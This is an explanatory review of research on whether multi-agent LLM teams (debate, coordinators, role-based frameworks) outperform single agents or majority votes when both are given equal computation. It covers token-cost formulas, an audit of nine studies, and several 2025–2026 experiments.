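Five agents that discuss a question for two rounds make ten model calls, while a single agent may make only one. If the team scores higher, the cause may be the discussion, the extra calls, or both, because a model working alone also does better when it can reason for longer or try several times. The papers that introduced the three frameworks mostly compared teams with agents that used much less computation, so their results don't separate the two effects.

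Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, proposes a method for separating the two, and illustrates it with results from Choi and colleagues' *Debate or Vote* (2025). These are average accuracies over 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One answer from one model | 0.670 |
| Vote among five independent answers | 0.747 |
| Debate among five agents, two rounds | 0.715 |

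Debate beats a single answer by 4.5 points. The vote makes it possible to split that gain into two parts:

$$\underbrace{0.715 - 0.670}_{\text{apparent gain}} = \underbrace{(0.747 - 0.670)}_{\text{computation}} + \underbrace{(0.715 - 0.747)}_{\text{coordination}}$$

The extra computation raised accuracy by nearly 8 points, but coordination lowered it by about 3. The five votes were the debaters' opening answers, which they wrote before reading anyone else's. Stopping after the first round and counting those answers would therefore have used less computation and been more accurate than continuing the debate.

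Voting works well when the model is right more often than not. If a model has a 70% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and its mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If its chance is 30%, the majority is right only 16% of the time. If five agents each fit the physics student's spring measurements and four ignore the uncertainties, the vote will return the wrong slope of 3.5 and make it look well supported.

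Voting also requires short answers that can be matched, and two correct programs for the same task are rarely identical line for line. Self-consistency is therefore a stronger alternative to teams in mathematics and question answering than in software.

#### How many answers does a debate cost?

A vote among five answers uses fewer tokens than a debate among five agents. To find a fair number, let one answer have a prompt of $c$ tokens and a reply of $\ell$ tokens. A debate with $K$ agents and $T$ rounds makes $KT$ calls, and from the second round on, each agent also reads the latest messages from the other $K-1$ agents. The total is

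$$KT(c+\ell) + (T-1)K(K-1)\ell$$

Dividing by the cost of one answer, $c+\ell$, gives the number of single answers that use the same number of tokens:

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r, \qquad r = \frac{\ell}{c+\ell}$$

Here $r$ is the reply's share of the tokens. For five agents, two rounds and $r = 0.5$,

$$k = 5 \times 2 + 1 \times 5 \times 4 \times 0.5 = 20$$

so a fair vote would have 20 answers. A third round raises the number to 35, or to about 52 if the agents reread the whole discussion each time. The formula treats reading and writing as equally expensive. Providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes, so in money the two-round debate would cost somewhere between 10 and 20 answers.

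To show that a team is better than a baseline, researchers have to give the baseline at least as many resources as the team. A baseline with fewer resources can still show that the team has no advantage, provided it does at least as well. The five-answer vote is therefore good evidence against the debate, even though it may have used only a quarter as many tokens.

### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi applied this reasoning to nine published studies. In 474 comparisons, the baseline had several samples or a matched budget. Teams did no better than the baseline in 352 of these (74%). On average they scored 4.2 points lower.

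In 268 of these comparisons, the difference was small enough that chance could easily have produced it. Teams were clearly behind in 171 and clearly ahead in 35. The audit also includes 123 cases in which a team beat a single answer and could be compared with a sampled baseline as well. The team lost its lead against the sampled baseline in 53 of these cases, but only 15 of those 53 teams had beaten the single answer by more than chance would explain, so some published gains were evidently weak even against a single answer.

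We can't infer from the audit how often teams help in general, because six of its nine studies were themselves sceptical audits and one study supplied 180 of the 516 team configurations. In many comparisons, the baseline also got several samples, but nobody checked whether it used the same number of tokens as the team. In 36% of the 474 comparisons, a baseline known to use no more of the measured resource matched or beat the team. That figure is safer than 74% for the claim that teams lose on equal terms.

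By contrast, teams scored higher in a study by Wunderlich and colleagues (2026), which tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. Debate scored 70.0% and a method that merges several agents' answers scored 71.4%, compared with 68.7% for a vote among ten answers. The systems used roughly comparable computation, though the researchers didn't match it question by question.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi didn't re-extract results from the papers that introduced the named frameworks, so the audit can't show how much their original gains would shrink against a better baseline. The audit doesn't cover MetaGPT, ChatDev or AutoGen. The most closely related framework it covers is AFlow, the workflow generator from MetaGPT's developers. Over 21 comparisons, AFlow averaged 1.4 points below a single answer and 5.0 points below a sampled baseline.

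Only 35 of the 474 comparisons, from two studies, involve programming, and all 35 concern repairing existing software or carrying out tasks on a command line. In these, teams scored an average of 7.5 points below the baseline and were clearly ahead in only one. None involved writing a new program from a written request, which is what MetaGPT and ChatDev do.

### How discussion can make answers worse

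It may seem odd that reading other agents' answers could lower accuracy. A simple model in *PACE* shows how it can happen. In each round, let an agent with a wrong answer switch to the right one with probability $a$, and an agent with the right answer switch to a wrong one with probability $b$. If a share $p$ of the agents are right, the expected change in that share is

$$(1-p)a - pb$$

which is zero when

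$$p^* = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

Suppose $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, so agents are three times as likely to accept a correction as to adopt a mistake. Then $p^* = 0.75$. Agents who start at 60% accuracy will improve, but agents who start at 80% will fall towards 75% with each round because they have more right answers to lose. The model leaves out that real agents are presumably more likely to switch when most of the others disagree with them.

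Discussion also makes the agents' answers more alike, which weakens any vote at the end. If the correlation between their errors is $\rho$, then $K$ agents are worth about

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1+(K-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth only 1.7.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also tested this directly with copies of Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. Five agents debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question. A vote among 16 independent answers scored 58.1% with 13,982 tokens. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance, but the debate used 40% more tokens with no gain in accuracy. All five debaters agreed on a wrong answer to 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five agents who never communicated. Agreement after a discussion is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between independent answers.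 Tian and Zhang saw something similar when their two Critics approved the same faulty simulation. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model, however, and a stronger one might be better at recognising a good argument.

### Does passing messages lose information?

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do at least as well. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything the single agent can read, and $M$ the messages that a team's agents write on the basis of $C$. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that

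$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Summarising a text can lose facts about the answer but can't add any.

The inequality also limits how accurate the final answer can be. A single agent could write the same messages $M$ to itself and then do whatever the team's last agent does with them. The best possible single agent therefore makes no more errors than the best possible team.

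This argument assumes that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly, which real models don't. They can fail to use a fact in the middle of a long text, and irrelevant passages can make their answers worse. If the agent in effect works from a degraded version of the context, $\tilde{C}$, the inequality no longer shows that it will do at least as well as a team, because $M$ may contain more information about the answer than $\tilde{C}$ does. A team could then do better by having one agent extract the relevant facts for another.

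The argument also assumes that the messages come only from $C$. An agent that searches the web or runs a simulation can bring back facts that aren't in $C$. So the theory fits reasoning about a fixed text much better than it fits most research.

#### Equal budgets for thinking

To test the prediction, Tran and Kiela used questions that require combining several facts, and gave the single agent and the team the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. In the main team, a planner divided the question into steps, and the agents working on those steps shared the budget. The researchers also tried debates, parallel subtasks, specialised roles and a judge choosing among independent answers. These are average accuracies over four models and two sets of questions at the two smallest budgets:

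| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Agents in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |

The teams did better at 100 tokens, but that is too few for either arrangement to reason usefully. At every larger budget, the single agent either had the best score or was statistically tied with the best, meaning that the 95% confidence intervals overlapped. This is a lenient standard. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on one set of questions, the single agent counted as tied at 500 tokens even though it scored 60.0% and both the sequential team and the debate scored 66.0%.

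Gemini's reasoning was also the hardest to control. The single agent's visible reasoning levelled off well below the budget the researchers requested, while a team produced more because it made several calls. Part of Gemini's apparent gain from teamwork may therefore come from extra thinking. When the researchers asked the single Gemini agent to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, its accuracy usually improved.

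The results suggest that dividing a fixed amount of reasoning among agents brings little or no benefit on this kind of question. These results don't cover programming, and none of the agents could look anything up.

### One agent in several roles

A common team design has a planner that sets the next goal, an executor that acts and a critic that steps in when progress stalls. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (Dylan, Brennan and colleagues, 2026) compared such a team with its executor working alone. Both ran on the same 7-billion-parameter model. An automatic method improved the role prompts by trial and error, with an equal number of model calls for each side.

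The comparison used 134 test tasks from ALFWorld, the household text game in AutoGen's demonstrations. The team succeeded on 76.9% and the single agent on 75.4%, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance ($p = 0.80$). The team solved nine tasks that the single agent failed, and the single agent solved seven that the team failed. Because their results differed on so few tasks, the team could still have a real advantage of up to about seven percentage points.

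The equal budget covered only the search for better prompts. On the test, the team made 1.8 times as many calls as the single agent (32.2 per task compared with 18.0) and still did not score clearly higher. On WebShop, a shopping task, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could also be due to chance.

The search produced a useful prompt for the executor but left the planner's and critic's prompts empty. Improving the executor's prompt alone raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 points. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain on ALFWorld from adding a third agent that supplied hints, and this result suggests that better instructions for the original agent might have achieved much of that gain. However, a 7-billion-parameter model may be too weak to plan or criticise well, so larger models should be tested separately.

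*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) tests whether one agent can replace a team by playing each role in turn. In MetaGPT's case, a single model would write the requirements, then the design, then the code, all in one conversation. The paper reports that the single agent performs as well as teams whose members share a base model, and costs less. It even matched one automatically designed team that mixed several models.

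Part of the saving comes from the key–value cache, which stores a model's intermediate calculations for text it has already processed. In one continuous conversation, the model can reuse those calculations at each step. Separate agents have different prompts and histories, so they process much of the same material again. Different models can't share a cache, so the paper leaves open the possibility that teams combining different models may still be useful.

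This is close to the comparison missing from the MetaGPT and ChatDev experiments. The single agent lacks the fresh context of a separate reviewer, which helped AutoGen's Safeguard spot unsafe code.

### When one member knows best

A group of experts and non-experts should ideally do as well as its best member. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested this with teams of four agents without assigned roles. The agents discussed each problem for four rounds and then voted.

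In one task, teams had to rank 15 items by their usefulness after a shipwreck. Only one agent on each team received the expert explanations behind the correct ranking. The teams did substantially worse than that agent alone, and telling them who the expert was improved their results only modestly. In the psychological studies that the researchers cite, human teams reliably match their expert once they know who it is.

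The transcripts suggest that this happened because the agents tended to look for a middle position. If the expert ranked an item second and the others ranked it tenth, the team might settle on sixth, even though no agent had a reason to rank it there. Teams that compromised more did worse, and larger teams compromised more.

The researchers also formed teams of different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and gave them difficult questions from five benchmarks. They measured the shortfall as

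$$\frac{\text{best member's score} - \text{team's score}}{\text{best member's score}}$$

If the best member scored 80% and the team 60%, for example, the shortfall would be 25%. The teams' shortfalls ranged from 6.3% to 41.1%. Matching the expert is a demanding standard, because the expert could change from one question to the next and a real user wouldn't know which model to trust each time. But the teams fell short even when the researchers told them who had the most expertise on the question. The teams also made at least 16 calls per question, so the gap can hardly be due to the expert using more computation.

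One benefit of compromise was that the team's results barely suffered when the researchers instructed one agent to sabotage the work. The other agents averaged its bad advice with their own views, just as they did with the expert's good advice. These findings apply most directly to open discussions like AutoGen's group chat. MetaGPT assigns each decision to a particular role, which leaves less room for averaging but also less protection from an Architect that makes bad decisions.

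### Tasks that divide into parts

The best evidence for teams comes from tasks that split naturally into parts. Kim and colleagues ran 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design, keeping the prompts and tools the same. They also gave the single agent the same maximum number of steps as a whole team, so it could take more steps than each team member.

They tried four kinds of team. Independent agents worked separately, and a final step joined their outputs without comparing them. Centralised teams had a coordinator, and decentralised teams debated as equals. A hybrid design combined a coordinator with some direct messages between agents. These are average success rates for two of the designs:

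| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent agents | Central coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research (Finance-Agent) | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Difficult searches (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in Minecraft (Plancraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% |

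On financial research, a team with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent. One agent could study news and regulation, another could study the company's official filings, and a third could study its operations, while the coordinator combined their findings. The single agent had to go through the same sources one after another and covered them less well.

Plancraft shows the opposite case. A single agent crafted a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and making the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only a third agent's job was necessary. The team's messages used up steps that it needed for crafting.

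Decentralised teams did slightly better than the single agent on difficult searches (35%) and office tasks (66%). No team design beat the single agent on average at repairing software, though each software and command-line score comes from only 20 tasks per combination. Across all six benchmarks, using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3%, but the effect varied enormously.

That pattern counts against an earlier suggestion, in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024), that collaboration might be a "shortcut" to greater intelligence. The paper, which describes MacNet, reported that quality rose slowly, then rapidly, then levelled off as the network gained agents. But each added agent also brought more computation, so the rising curve alone can't show how much collaboration contributed. In later work, including AutoScientists, adding agents did not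 reliably help.

#### The 45% rule

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb, that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of the tasks. It comes from a regression in which the benefit of more agents depends on the single agent's score $P$. In the regression's standardised units, more agents help while

$$0.040 - 0.236P > 0$$

or while $P$ is below 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

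It makes sense that teams help less when a single agent already does well, because there is less room for improvement. But the threshold could be well above or below 45%, because the 95% confidence interval for the first coefficient runs from −0.074 to 0.155. The benchmark averages don't fit the threshold well either. Single agents scored below 45% on three benchmarks, but teams gained a lot on only one of them, and decentralised teams gained a little on office tasks, where the single agent scored 63%. Whether the task divides into parts seems to predict better if a team will help. The full regression, which also accounts for tools and communication, picked the best design in 87% of held-out cases.

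Even with equal steps, centralised teams used almost four times as many tokens as single agents on average, and hybrid teams about six times as many, so part of the gain on financial tasks may come from extra computation. The setup joined the independent agents' reports together without counting votes. Their poor scores therefore show that joining reports is a bad way to use several attempts, but they don't test self-consistency.

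The paper also estimates "error amplification" at 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures refer to the extra work that coordination failures caused in the traces. The rate of wrong final results was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

### Anthropic's research system

Web research can be divided among agents in much the same way as financial research. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, from June 2025, describes the company's Research feature, which uses a lead agent and parallel subagents. In Anthropic's internal tests, a Claude Opus 4 leader with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent*. A language model graded the results. Willison had been sceptical of multi-agent systems until he read Anthropic's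 account.

According to Anthropic's figures, as reported in *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*, a single agent uses roughly 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team uses roughly 15 times as many. If those averages held in the internal test, the team used almost four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a set of difficult web searches. This is a correlation, but it suggests that much of the team's 90.2% advantage came from more reading and reasoning.

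A team may still be the practical way to do that reading. A single agent has one context window, and once search results fill it, the agent has to drop or compress earlier findings to keep searching. Subagents with their own windows avoid this, and they save the user time by working in parallel. The fairest comparison would be with several single agents that each run a complete, independent search, followed by one call to merge their reports. If they did as well with the same resources, the lead agent's planning would be adding little.

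Anthropic considers such teams less effective for work whose parts depend closely on each other, such as coding, according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*. Two agents can read different websites without interfering with each other, but if they edit different parts of a program, each edit may depend on a decision that the other agent hasn't made yet, as happened in Shen and colleagues' expert team.

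### When each agent has different evidence

Messages between agents can't add new facts about the answer if every agent has the same evidence. At least some communication is necessary when each agent has a different part of the evidence, as might happen with hospitals that can't share patient records.

However, agents don't necessarily communicate well when they need to. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a "hidden profile", a type of problem from social psychology. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. They all saw four criteria that favoured the wrong candidate. Each also saw two of six other criteria, and those six together favoured the right one. A team that shared all its information would easily find the right candidate.

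| Method | Correct choices | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Vote among five agents, no discussion | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Debate among the five agents | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Debate with messages from unrelated questions | 24.8% | 34,819 |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |

Debate beat voting, even when the vote used 30 answers and nearly the same number of tokens as the debate. That vote chose correctly only 1% of the time. Voting fails here because each agent's partial evidence points to the wrong candidate, so adding votes only makes a wrong majority more likely.

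But the debaters did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time, and worse than agents who received irrelevant messages, perhaps because those messages didn't repeat the case for the wrong candidate. The debaters mentioned all the private criteria in only 6% of the debates. The test used Llama 3.1 8B again, so stronger models may well share evidence better.

In the last row, one agent with all the evidence was right five times as often as the debaters and used about 3% as many tokens. Splitting evidence among agents makes sense when it won't fit in one context or when privacy rules keep it apart. If a designer splits it only to give each role its own document, the team has to piece together evidence that a single agent would have had from the start.

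Differences in evidence can also distort comparisons. A team may do better than a single agent because its planner ran more searches or read longer documents. To avoid this, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave five arrangements of agents the same model (Claude Opus 4.6), tools and prompt template, and turned off web search. Each arrangement estimated the probabilities of 100 real events from a prediction market, all settled after the end of the model's training data.

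Two arrangements offered the best combinations of accuracy and cost. In an exploratory analysis, the design that pushed agents towards consensus stood out most from the others. But five arrangements make ten pairs, and with that many comparisons some difference is likely to look significant by chance. After the researchers corrected for this, no pair differed significantly. The study also controlled the information available to the agents but let total computation vary between arrangements. A comparison of teams with single agents needs to control both.

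### Different models and outside checks

A team may have a better chance if its members make different mistakes. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), one of the nine studies in the audit, mixed GPT-4o-mini with Llama 3.1 70B in four debate methods. With one method, the mixed team scored 76.7% over nine benchmarks, while a team using only GPT-4o-mini scored 74.3% and one using only Llama scored 69.9%. With another, AgentVerse, the mixed team scored 74.0%, below the 75.7% of the all-GPT-4o-mini team.

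That experiment didn't include a vote between the two models as a baseline, though votes can mix models too. In the abstract-screening study, averaging the scores of three different models saved more work than letting them debate. Mixing models doesn't guarantee a gain for voting either. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two small models, their errors became noticeably less alike, but the vote's accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

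An outside check could help more, because it changes which answers survive a discussion. In the earlier example, agents corrected mistakes with probability 0.3 and adopted them with probability 0.1, so their accuracy moved towards 75%. Suppose a test now accepts 90% of the good changes and only 10% of the bad ones. The probabilities become 0.27 and 0.01, and accuracy moves towards

$$\frac{0.27}{0.27 + 0.01} \approx 96\%$$

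For a program, the check might be a set of tests or a known solution to the same equations, but it would have to examine the result and not just whether the code runs.

A single agent can use the same check, so a fair comparison has to include it on both sides. In one of the audit's largest leads, a team designed by human experts scored 96.5% on a benchmark, while a vote among five answers from a model scored 57.0%. But the team had specialised tools and checks that the model lacked, so it is unclear how much of the lead came from working as a team. The coder-and-tester experiment by Hamdi and colleagues leaves a similar question open.
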